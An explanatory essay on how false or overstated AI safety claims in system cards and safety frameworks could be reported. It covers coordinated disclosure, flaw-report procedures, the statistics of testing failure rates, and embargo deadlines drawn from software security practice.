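# Public channels for reporting false or overstated AI safety claims

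## What AI developers claim about safety, and how software defects are reported

AI developers publish safety claims, which are statements about their models' behavior, testing and safeguards. Some of these claims are wrong. A model card is a document that accompanies a model and sets out its uses and limits. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI described its language model OLMo so broadly in the model card that a reader could think legal advice was a supported use. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how a tester then asked OLMo for legal advice and easily got it, some of it incorrect or made up.

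Software security has had rules for decades for outsiders who find a defect in someone else's product. They report it privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish. Whether the same rules could work for a wrong statement about an AI system depends largely on the type of statement and how it is wrong.

### Where safety claims appear

AI developers make most of their safety claims in four places. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is published with a model and describes the model's intended uses, test results, safeguards and known limits. A safety framework is a company policy that states which risks the developer will assess and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. In a risk report, the developer makes a case for how much danger its current models pose and explains why it considers that danger acceptable. The fourth place is public statements,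 which include blog posts, testimony, interviews and executives' online posts.

These documents differ a lot in how specifically they commit the developer. A system card usually contains numbers, while a framework consists largely of commitments about the future. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low. They acknowledge that this may be natural in a young field, but they also found the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. The vagueness matters more now that legislators rely on these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large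 developers to publish a framework.

### Three kinds of claim

What it takes to check a claim is a better guide than where it appears. On that basis there are three kinds.

Product claims concern systems that the public can use, such as a claim that a chatbot refuses to help with nerve agents. Anyone with an account can test one, but models give different answers to the same question, and a single bad answer refutes only a claim that the model never gives one. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) also points out that users of a hosted model cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody outside the developer can reproduce a fault once it has been repaired. Someone who wants to disprove a product claim therefore needs a record of the date, the exact prompts and the results of repeated trials.

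Evaluation claims are about test results, such as a model scoring below a danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge. To repeat the test, an outsider needs the same version of the model, often without the public product's filters, along with the prompts, the tools the model could use and the scoring rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets a reader judge whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Some developers give outside testers access, usually through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developer can influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. A critic without such a contract can usually show only that the public product behaves differently from the reported result. This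 is weaker evidence than repeating the test, because the public product may not be what the developer tested.

Conduct claims describe what a developer and its staff do internally, including who supervises a training run, who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and whether a safety team signed off before release. Testing the product cannot reveal any of this, so outsiders learn that a conduct claim is wrong from a leak, a former employee, a court file or the company's own admission.

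An auditor with inside access can at present only partly settle claims about a company's conduct, because the auditor must still accept part of the company's account. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. They sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how little the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

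One sentence in a system card can contain all three kinds of claim. Suppose a developer writes that its filter blocks requests for malware, that the filter caught 98% of them in pre-release testing, and that a staff team reviews any that get through. A member of the public can try the filter, a tester with access can repeat the test, and only an insider knows whether the review team exists.

### How a claim can be wrong

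A claim may be false when the developer makes it, for example, if the developer reports a test it had not run. Proving this requires evidence of what was true on the day of publication. That evidence does not by itself prove a lie, since whoever wrote the claim may have believed it.

More often, probably, a claim is overstated, meaning that it has some support but less than its wording suggests. For example, a developer might test refusals only in English, then write that the model refuses harmful requests without mentioning that limit. The claims in OLMo's card were also overstated, but they were deliberately set too high to meet because the card was the target in a public contest. It is hard to decide whether a report of overstatement proves what it alleges, because both sides can accept the same evidence and still disagree about what an ordinary reader would have understood.

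Some safety claims are true when made but stop being true after an update. Developers frequently adjust their models and the software around them, and users change what they do with them. Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Developers could do the same in system cards. Without such conditions, a reader of an old card cannot know whether it still describes the product, and a critic who shows that it doesn't has not shown that the developer lied or exaggerated.

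A broken promise is a different case, because nothing was false on the day the company made it. The critic has to show what the company promised to do, by when, and that it failed to do it by then. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found makes this hard to show. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards at some level of risk, critics can hardly prove that it broke the promise. And if it revises the framework before the promise falls due, people will argue about which version binds it.

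### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling the party that can fix a defect, then telling the public after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases for decades. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is the most useful recent text on the reasons behind the rules. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

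The first step in reporting a defect is finding it, but probing someone else's system can look like a crime. Software vendors therefore publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that states which tests they allow. It should include a safe harbour, a promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to sue over it. CISA and its partners want the permitted scope to be as wide as possible because attackers do not limit themselves to permitted targets. They also want researchers to stop once they have confirmed the defect, without copying data or bringing the service down.

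Next the finder sends a private report. Attackers can exploit a defect that becomes public before a fix exists, and a private report gives the vendor time to fix it first. The joint guide suggests that vendors post a small file named security.txt on their websites with contact details, accept anonymous reports, and reply within about two or three business days. It advises against using the ordinary customer support desk, where staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident. A coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA can assist when a vendor needs help handling reports, or when a defect affects many vendors. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, reports that CISA used CERT/CC's case-handling platform, VINCE, from 2020 until 17 September 2026, when it moved to a version that it manages itself.

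In triage, the vendor checks whether the report is valid and how urgent it is. The volume of reports is a growing problem. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, each a defect that somebody had to verify.

The fix is usually a patch, but a change of settings or another safeguard may be enough. The guide recommends showing the fix to the finder, who can check that it works, and looking for the same type of mistake elsewhere in the product. This work takes place during the embargo, the period between the private report and publication. The embargo's end date puts pressure on a vendor that would otherwise have little reason to hurry. CISA and its partners note that long embargoes are risky because an attacker may find the defect independently, and the more parties know about it, the more likely a leak is.

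A confirmed defect gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. CVE-2019-20634, for instance, is a weakness in a machine learning system from the security company Proofpoint that could help an attacker build a copy of the model. MITRE, a US non-profit, manages the catalogue and CISA sponsors it. "Numbering authorities" assign the identifiers, and CISA counted 453 of them in a statement on the programme's funding. Many are vendors, which assign identifiers to defects in their own products. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* also mention coordinators, vulnerability databases and bounty providers.

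Vendors that assign CVE numbers to defects in their own products could use that role to deny defects, but their decisions can be appealed. Cattell and colleagues give the example of the Apache Software Foundation, which decides first on reports about its own projects; disputes can then go to MITRE. Under the programme's rules, the CVE Board may also revoke a numbering authority's status for serious or repeated breaches.

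Severity scores help customers decide which patches to install first when they don't have time to install them all. The scores usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, a forum of incident response teams. CVSS rates a defect from 0 to 10 based on judgements about how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow.

The vendor, the finder and the coordinator may each publish an advisory, which states what the defect is, which versions have it, whether attackers are already using it, and what to do. The joint guide asks vendors to keep advisories free of paywalls and logins, and to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and "silent fixes", in which a vendor repairs a defect without mentioning it. Customers are much less likely to install a patch if they don't know what it is for. This reason is weaker for a chatbot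 that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer installs the fix for everyone at once.

Finally, the finder gets credit in the advisory and sometimes a bounty, which encourages people to look for defects and report them. Vendors can run bounty programmes themselves or hire platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd to receive the reports and deal with the finders. AI developers use these platforms too, but Longpre and Appel found in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that the developers' bounties often cover only security defects.

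Much of this began as custom, and governments have since made parts of it mandatory. US civilian federal agencies must publish a disclosure policy, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software suppliers to have one.

### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

This whole reporting system depends on what counts as a vulnerability. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, that is, to read what they shouldn't, alter it, or knock it out of service. OLMo's legal advice does not qualify, because there was no attacker and the system kept running as before.

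Cattell and colleagues proposed the word "flaw" for such cases, meaning unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has defined for the model, whether or not an attacker is involved. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) broadens the term to any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It defines a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, which is a real-world event that has already brought harm, loss or a breach of policy. It defines "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard", and the only difference is that security professionals use the first term and safety engineers the second. For example, a chatbot's tendency to invent case law is a hazard, and it led to an incident when lawyers filed court briefs that relied on the invented cases.

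The narrower definition of "flaw" suits product claims well, because it compares a model's behaviour with what the developer wrote down. But it covers only the behaviour of models. If a company announces that staff watch every training run and nobody does, no model has misbehaved, so the false claim is not a flaw under this definition, nor is it a vulnerability or incident in the ordinary sense. The broader definition might cover the case if an announcement counts as a policy.

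### Two ways to close a report

A software defect report normally leads the vendor to patch the product. For machine learning, Cattell and colleagues list retraining a model, altering its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. The last of these changes a document rather than the model. The Allen Institute used this remedy when it rewrote its model card to exclude legal advice from the model's purpose.

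When someone proves a safety claim false, should the report stay open until the developer changes the system, or is a corrected statement enough? A correction may be enough for an overstated claim. It seems much less adequate when a developer announced a safeguard and then did not operate it, because deleting the announcement would make the record accurate but leave the safeguard missing.

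## Proposals for treating a broken safety claim as a reportable flaw

The most detailed plan for reporting a mismatch between a model and its documentation is Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024. They took private reporting and vendor triage from software security. But the finder has to prove a flaw, which is judged against the developer's own documentation, rather than a vulnerability, which is defined the same way for every product.

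### Judging a model by its developer's own words

Cattell and colleagues abandon a universal definition of a flaw because everyone expects machine learning models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may require only new training data. A simple method that gets any message past the filter is much more serious. Developers would also consider some outputs unacceptable even once. Whether an error counts as a flaw depends on what the model is for.

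The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one product and not in another. Meta published a long model card for Llama 2, while the French company Mistral released an early model for others to adapt, with a short card that contained few promises. An offensive answer might contradict Meta's card but not Mistral's. Microsoft's bounty programme for AI products similarly excluded prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, unless the attack exposed another user's privileged information.

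A written standard also helps outsiders. Facebook's moderation models enforce a long and intricate rulebook, and someone who finds a wrongly deleted post can hardly tell whether the system is defective or made an understandable mistake. If the developer publishes the system's purpose and expected error rates, that person and the developer can at least argue about the same text. A drawback is that developers write the standard by which others judge them.

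### What the card has to contain

For this to work, the system card needs a section on intent and a section on scope. Under intent, the developer gives a mission statement and as many precise measures as possible. In one of Cattell and colleagues' examples, the maker of a malware detector states that, for every customer with more than 100 devices, the detector wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000 and misses one malicious file in ten. A customer could check that against its own records. Another example is an image generator described as "free of demographic bias". Nobody could check that claim without a measure, so they suggest that pictures of people in a given profession should match the demographics of that profession in the United States.

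Under "scope," the developer lists known problems that it cannot or will not fix within about a year, so that nobody spends time reporting them. The maker of the malware detector might admit there that criminals can evade it by compressing their files.

The system card has to cover the whole product, including any filters around the model. A language model may be able to produce hate speech that a separate filter stops. If the developer writes in the system card that the filter blocks hate speech, any hate speech that reaches a user is reportable, even if the model's own card includes a warning that the model could produce it.

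### From submission to appeal

The finder submits a set of inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that these outputs contradict the card. A single example is enough to file a report. The finder also uses the template to indicate whether the error is a one-off or systematic.

The vendor can then reject the report on three grounds. In triage, it checks whether the samples support the description, and if they don't, it can reject the report on technical grounds. It next compares the behaviour with the card, and can reject the report if the problem is out of scope or the behaviour is consistent with the stated intent. It can also object on statistical grounds if the samples seem to support the report but are incomplete or unrepresentative, though it may ask for more data instead.

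A finder who disagrees can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. Suppose someone submits 200 pictures of engineers, nearly all of them men, and the vendor replies that its full records show no such pattern. The panel can ask for those records and decide with the vendor whether they are too sensitive for the finder to see. If the records do not resolve the complaint, the panel recognises the flaw over the vendor's objection, and the vendor should start work on a remedy. If a developer promised an exact demographic match with no margin of error, any deviation breaks the promise, but the panel may decline to recognise a deviation within industry standards as a flaw.

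Once the vendor or the panel accepts a report, the system stores the samples and reruns them periodically, because a fault fixed in one version may return in the next. For safety claims, reruns after each update would also show whether a corrected card was still accurate.

The last part of the plan covers uses that a developer never mentioned. If many people use a general chatbot for medical questions, a "common use" clause would bring those questions within scope, even if the original card didn't mention them. Cattell and colleagues don't set the threshold, which could be a percentage of users or a number of deployments, but they suggest reviewing uses quarterly or twice a year. When a report concerns such a use, the panel would consult the vendor and consider how severe and widespread the harm is. It could then call for a change to the card or interim protections, or decide that the public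 should know about the problem even though it remains out of scope. A trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 used much of this procedure.

### Flaws that several developers share

Cattell and colleagues mostly describe a dispute between one finder and one vendor. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, covers the system that would have to handle such reports. Its 34 authors included people from Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Longpre says that finders currently either email a developer and never see the report again, or shame the company on social media, and that neither ensures a fix.

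Their first proposal is a standard report. According to Longpre and Appel, it identifies the system and the time of testing, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and includes tags that help the developer prioritize it. For bad outputs, it should also include how often relevant prompts produce them. The form has to vary because someone who has seen actual harm needs to give different information from someone who has found a risk. Longpre and colleagues later built such a form in FLARE-AI.

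Developers would run disclosure programmes with a published policy, a broad scope that includes safety as well as security, and a safe harbour for people who follow the rules. Many companies offer only an email address. Longpre and Appel want an interface that lets finders report anonymously and still talk to the developer while it reproduces and fixes the problem.

The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Many flaws are "transferable", meaning a method that works on one system often works on others, so a finder who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed. The centre would send each report to every affected party, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it.

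Transferable flaws are more complicated when the report concerns a claim. Suppose a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards, works on five chatbots, but only two of the developers have written that their products resist that kind of attack. All five need to know about the jailbreak, but only those two have a false statement to correct. A coordination centre could send all five the same technical report, but someone would still have to compare the result with each developer's card. Cattell and colleagues give that job to the vendor and the panel.

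### Testing a claimed failure rate

Suppose a developer writes in its system card that its model complies with harmful requests 1% of the time. A tester decides in advance to draw 500 prompts at random from a public collection, sends each one once, and counts the failures. If the card is right and the prompts are the kind the developer meant, the expected number of failures is 500 × 0.01 = 5.

The count will vary by chance. If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of exactly k failures is C(500, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(500−k), where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 500. Eight or more failures would then occur about 13% of the time, ten or more about 3%, and 12 or more about 0.5%. Twelve failures are therefore strong evidence against the card's claim, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1% to about 4%.

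Now suppose the tester made 5,000 attempts and picked out the 12 failures. At a rate of 1%, 5,000 attempts should produce about 50 failures. If there were only 12, the failure rate was 0.24%, lower than the developer claimed. If there were 50, the card was accurate, but the tester could still have submitted 12 of them with 488 successes, and that file would look exactly like the honest one. A subtler method is to run several batches of 500 and publish the worst. Even if the card is right, the chance that at least one batch contains 12 or more failures is about 5% with ten batches and about 40% with 100.

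The vendor can't detect this kind of selection from the samples alone, so the finder has to disclose every attempt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for academic experiments that would also suit flaw reports. Researchers using it state how many versions of a prompt they tried and decide beforehand how to treat malformed, refused or filtered responses. Searching hard for a failure is legitimate if the developer claimed that the model never fails, since one reproducible example disproves that claim. Such a search does not test a claim about how often the model fails on ordinary requests.

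The card also has to make clear what the 1% is a percentage of. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 risky prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 (about 14%) to 1,554 (27%). A developer reporting the share of unsafe responses and a critic reporting the share of prompts that can produce one would both be correct.

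Repeated runs also matter for individual prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority verdict over 20 runs at varying settings. The verdict from a single answer differed from the majority verdict for about 7.5% of prompts.

Scoring also adds errors. Testers often use a second language model to judge the answers, and when one of the Broadwaters scored 200 responses by hand, the automated scores matched on 80% of them. Even a much better judge could make an accurate card look false when the claimed failure rate is 1%. If it wrongly marked 2% of harmless answers as failures, it would add about ten false failures to a run of 500.

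A report that disputes a failure rate therefore needs:

- the exact sentence in dispute, with the date and version of the card
- the model version, or the dates of testing if the version is hidden
- the rule for choosing prompts, with some proof that the tester fixed it before seeing results, such as a timestamped file
- all attempts, including successes, abandoned prompts and discarded answers
- the number of runs per prompt and the settings, especially temperature, which controls how random the answers are
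- the scoring rule, and a human check of a sample if a model did the scoring
- the number of failures expected under the claim, the number found, and the probability of a result at least that extreme

This is a lot to ask of a volunteer, and it still may not catch a moderate overstatement. If the true failure rate were 2%, double the claim, 500 runs would produce 12 or more failures only about 30% of the time. Very low rates are even harder to verify. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes some ten million runs. Refuting such a claim takes far fewer runs when it is badly wrong, since even two failures in 5,000 randomly chosen prompts would occur only about 0.1% of the time if the claim were true.

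Developers should meet the same standard. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines a published comparison in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed existing models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On a public set of 250 prompts that test for needless refusals, o1 got about 232 right and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222, a difference that could be due to chance. The public results alone could not support the claim that o1 was better; larger internal datasets did support it, but outsiders cannot rerun those tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns more broadly that common ways of reporting benchmark results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

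### Developers who promise little

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure gives an advantage to companies that make vague promises, which are already hard to enforce. Anyone with 500 prompts can challenge a company's published 1% failure rate, but a competitor's claim of "robust safeguards" is too vague to test in this way. Cattell and colleagues concede that Mistral's model card was too sparse for their process. They hope that disputes will make cards more precise over time, but a developer could just as easily respond to a dispute by deleting the number.

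Developers already loosen their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Leaving aside newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where the developer published an account of its revision, readers could not learn from it exactly what had changed in 64% of cases. The figure was 30% when a change counted as disclosed if the developer at least pointed to the type of commitment affected. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The revised threshold refers only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

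Language models did much of the coding behind these numbers, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Zhu also studied how frameworks change, not why, so the numbers don't show that flaw reports would make developers vaguer. They do show that the text critics use to judge a company can change without a clear announcement.

The common-use clause answers only part of this objection, because it can bring medical questions within a card's scope but does not set an acceptable error rate for medical answers. A better reply is to have someone other than the developer decide what a card must contain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have a motive to disclose selectively, and suggests outside audits and checks by the platforms that host models. Zhu would require developers to list each material change to a commitment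 and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. An adjudication panel could also publish a finding that a statement is too vague to test, which would at least embarrass the developer who made it.

### Claims too loose to be false

Many claims have some content but very little that a critic could refute. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish a bare result, such as a refusal rate on a named test, from a conclusion that the model is safe enough. The conclusion matters more to regulators and the public, but developers usually publish less of the evidence for it. The table adapts four of their examples.

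| Claim | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a named benchmark | Prompts, judging method, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the pass mark |
| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, scoring rules, model version, the written principles used in training | The jailbreaks and scoring rules |
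| Outside testers found no added help with weapons of mass destruction above the threshold | Test procedure, threshold and reasons for it, scope of the tests | The procedure and the reasons for the threshold |
| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and any independent access |

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose tying the strength of a safety claim to the evidence that others can examine. Authors would list every safety claim and state which version of the model they tested, in what setting, with which safeguards running, and how uncertain the result is. If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel could review it. If that is also impossible, the authors would have to weaken the claim and could no longer use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.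 The proposal was written for papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that can reject a submission, but nobody has that power over a system card that a company posts on its own website.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they explained the context of the testing. The average was only 0.86. Reports scored lowest on how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15) and on what access and resources they had (0.35). Without details about access, someone challenging a safety claim cannot tell whether the safeguards were switched on.

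*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, most often the temperature or maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside parties gave about 17% of them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there is rarely a second measurement to compare. Most of these results concern capabilities. Safety benchmarks look somewhat better in that developers are seldom the only ones reporting on them.

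Official guidance does not yet cover claims about safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that deals only with automated benchmarks. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, expressly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. Critics would most often want to repeat those tests.

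### The developer as judge in its own case

The developer receives a report first and has an interest in rejecting it, even when the safety claim is precise and the report is careful. Statistical grounds for rejection are the easiest to abuse. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor might reject a valid report by asserting that its system operates within normal limits, which nobody outside the company can verify. A vendor might also reject a report and then quietly fix the problem.

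Many finders currently have no formal way to submit a challenge for a developer to accept or reject. In *EvalCards*, a separate proposal from Evaluation Cards, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation for OLMo 2, Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0 and found no structured way to dispute a published evaluation result for any of them. Gemini's guidance pointed users to a developer forum. Dhar and colleagues want each evaluation report to link to a form for challenges and name the team that must respond. Developers would also publish their criteria and deadlines for deciding challenges, and correct the report or test further when a challenge succeeds.

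Published criteria would make it harder to reject a report without giving reasons, but the developer would still make the decision. The appeal panel addresses this objection. Its main strength is that it can see confidential data, which lets a company defend itself without revealing trade secrets. But a finder who loses an appeal because of records that only the panel and the company have seen cannot respond to them. The panel would need to publish its reasons in enough detail to show what kind of evidence decided the case.

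The panel's members would also have to be independent. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that few people are qualified to review such evidence and that many of them have ties to the developers. They propose a panel of staff from government AI safety institutes and academics without company affiliations, who would serve fixed three-year terms and stand aside if they had worked with the developer in the past five years. Cattell and colleagues suggest using the expert panels that policymakers already plan for AI audits, and expect few appeals because most reports would be settled directly, as in software. Appeals may be more common for overstated claims, because the two sides can agree on the test results and still dispute the wording. The framework is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the panel's decisions can stop taking part.

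## Embargo periods: economic models, patch records and evaluators' policies

While a finder and a developer argue over a report, other people keep relying on the disputed claim. In software security, a deadline limits how long publication can be delayed. Economists have modelled how long this embargo should last, and researchers have measured how vendors respond to publication. Some of the assumptions in this work on software bugs fail when the defect is a false statement.

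### A model of the best deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled disclosure as a game between a social planner, such as CERT/CC, and a software vendor. The planner learns of a vulnerability, tells the vendor, and sets a protected period T after which it will publish. The vendor then chooses τ, the day it releases a patch. The planner cannot order the vendor to patch and can influence it only through T.

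The vendor pays C(τ) to make the patch, which costs more when the vendor hurries. It also bears a share λ of its customers' losses from attacks, L(τ, T), through lost sales and a damaged reputation. The vendor therefore minimises C(τ) + λL(τ, T), while the planner wants to minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T). Since λ is normally less than 1, the vendor patches later than the planner would like.

Customers' losses depend on the length of the protected period, T, because attackers have to find a secret bug themselves but can read about a public one. A shorter period therefore makes delay more expensive for the vendor, but customers face more attacks if the patch isn't ready before it ends.

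A simplified example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose attacks cost customers $1,000 a day while the bug is secret and $9,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of these losses. Suppose also that the patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a 60-day patch costs $60,000 and a 120-day patch costs $30,000.

Without a deadline, the vendor waits until another day's delay saves less on the patch than the $250 it adds to the vendor's share of the losses, which happens at √(3,600,000 ÷ 250) = 120 days. Counting all the losses, which grow by $1,000 a day, the best day to patch would be day √(3,600,000 ÷ 1,000) = 60. If the bug is already public, each day of delay costs the vendor $2,250, so it patches on day √(3,600,000 ÷ 2,250) = 40. This vendor will therefore meet any deadline between 40 and 120 days by patching on the last day allowed.

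| Deadline | Patch released | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 40 | $90,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 40 | $90,000 | $360,000 | $450,000 |

This matches the general result that Arora and colleagues derived. The planner should make the protected period shorter than the vendor would like, and the patch sometimes arrives on the day of the deadline. Immediate publication is the worst option in this example, but a moderate deadline is better than none.

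The result depends heavily on λ, the share of its customers' losses that the vendor bears, because a deadline works only if the vendor is harmed when customers learn of the bug. If the vendor bore only 1% of those losses, it would take 200 days to patch even a public bug, and a 60-day deadline would leave customers exposed for 140 days after disclosure.

Arora and colleagues also extended the model in two ways. In the first, the vendor chooses the patch's quality as well as its date, and more time does not always produce a better patch. In the second, some customers who know about the bug can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature. These workarounds give the planner more leverage, so it shortens the protected period further. They can also raise the total cost, because customers who use them leave the others worse off.

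Another paper, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, models the release of an update as a form of disclosure, since attackers can learn from it what was wrong with the old version. Users then decide whether the protection is worth the trouble of installing the update. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search with little effort for vulnerabilities that the vendor does not yet know about. If searching takes a lot of effort, an update may reveal a vulnerability that attackers would not have found.

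### Do vendors patch faster after publication?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested the central assumption by comparing how quickly vendors patched secret bugs with how quickly they patched public ones. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. The comparison used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not already done so.

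Publishing a vulnerability raised the chance that the vendor would patch it on a given day to nearly two and a half times its previous level. With a hypothetical 1% daily chance of patching each secret bug, a vendor would take about 69 days to patch half of them, compared with about 28 days at 2.5%. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. A second public data set gave consistent results.

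This is fairly good evidence that publication puts pressure on vendors, but nobody assigned the bugs to secrecy or publication at random, so those that become public early may differ from the rest in ways that a severity rating doesn't capture. The study is also about patches for software that customers install, and there seem to be no comparable data on how long AI developers take to correct a disputed statement.

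The longest record of a fixed deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in software from Google and other companies. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors decide when to fix vulnerabilities. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team then began giving every vendor 90 days to release a fix.

Project Zero (2019) reports in an FAQ it keeps updated that, by 29 July 2025, 2,131 vulnerabilities had been subject to its 90-day deadline and it had published 95 of them when no patch was available. It concludes that vendors fixed 95.5% of the vulnerabilities under the deadline.

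The phrase "under the deadline" is a little generous because it includes fixes made during an extension. From February 2015, the team allowed 14 extra days if a vendor committed to shipping a fix within them. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The other 60 were published unfixed. Many vendors evidently finish close to the deadline, as the model predicts, though some of the fixes made during the extension were in monthly updates that happened to fall a few days after the 90-day deadline.

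Project Zero also says that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Neither figure has a comparison group. The team employs well-known specialists and sends unusually good reports, and it acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its bugs over reports that came without a deadline. A volunteer with an equally strict deadline might get a slower response.

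Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor design flaws. Keeping exceptions this rare helps make a deadline believable. Google's older rules also discouraged vendors from dismissing reports. If a vendor called a bug invalid or declined to fix it, Google published the details at once, along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. The same rule would suit safety claims well, because a developer that insists its statement is accurate doesn't need time to correct it.

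### Project Zero's new timetable

Until November 2026, Project Zero's publication date for a bug depended on when the bug was fixed. Under its *90+30 policy*, introduced in 2021, the team published 30 days after a timely patch to give users time to install it. A bug fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 on day 113.

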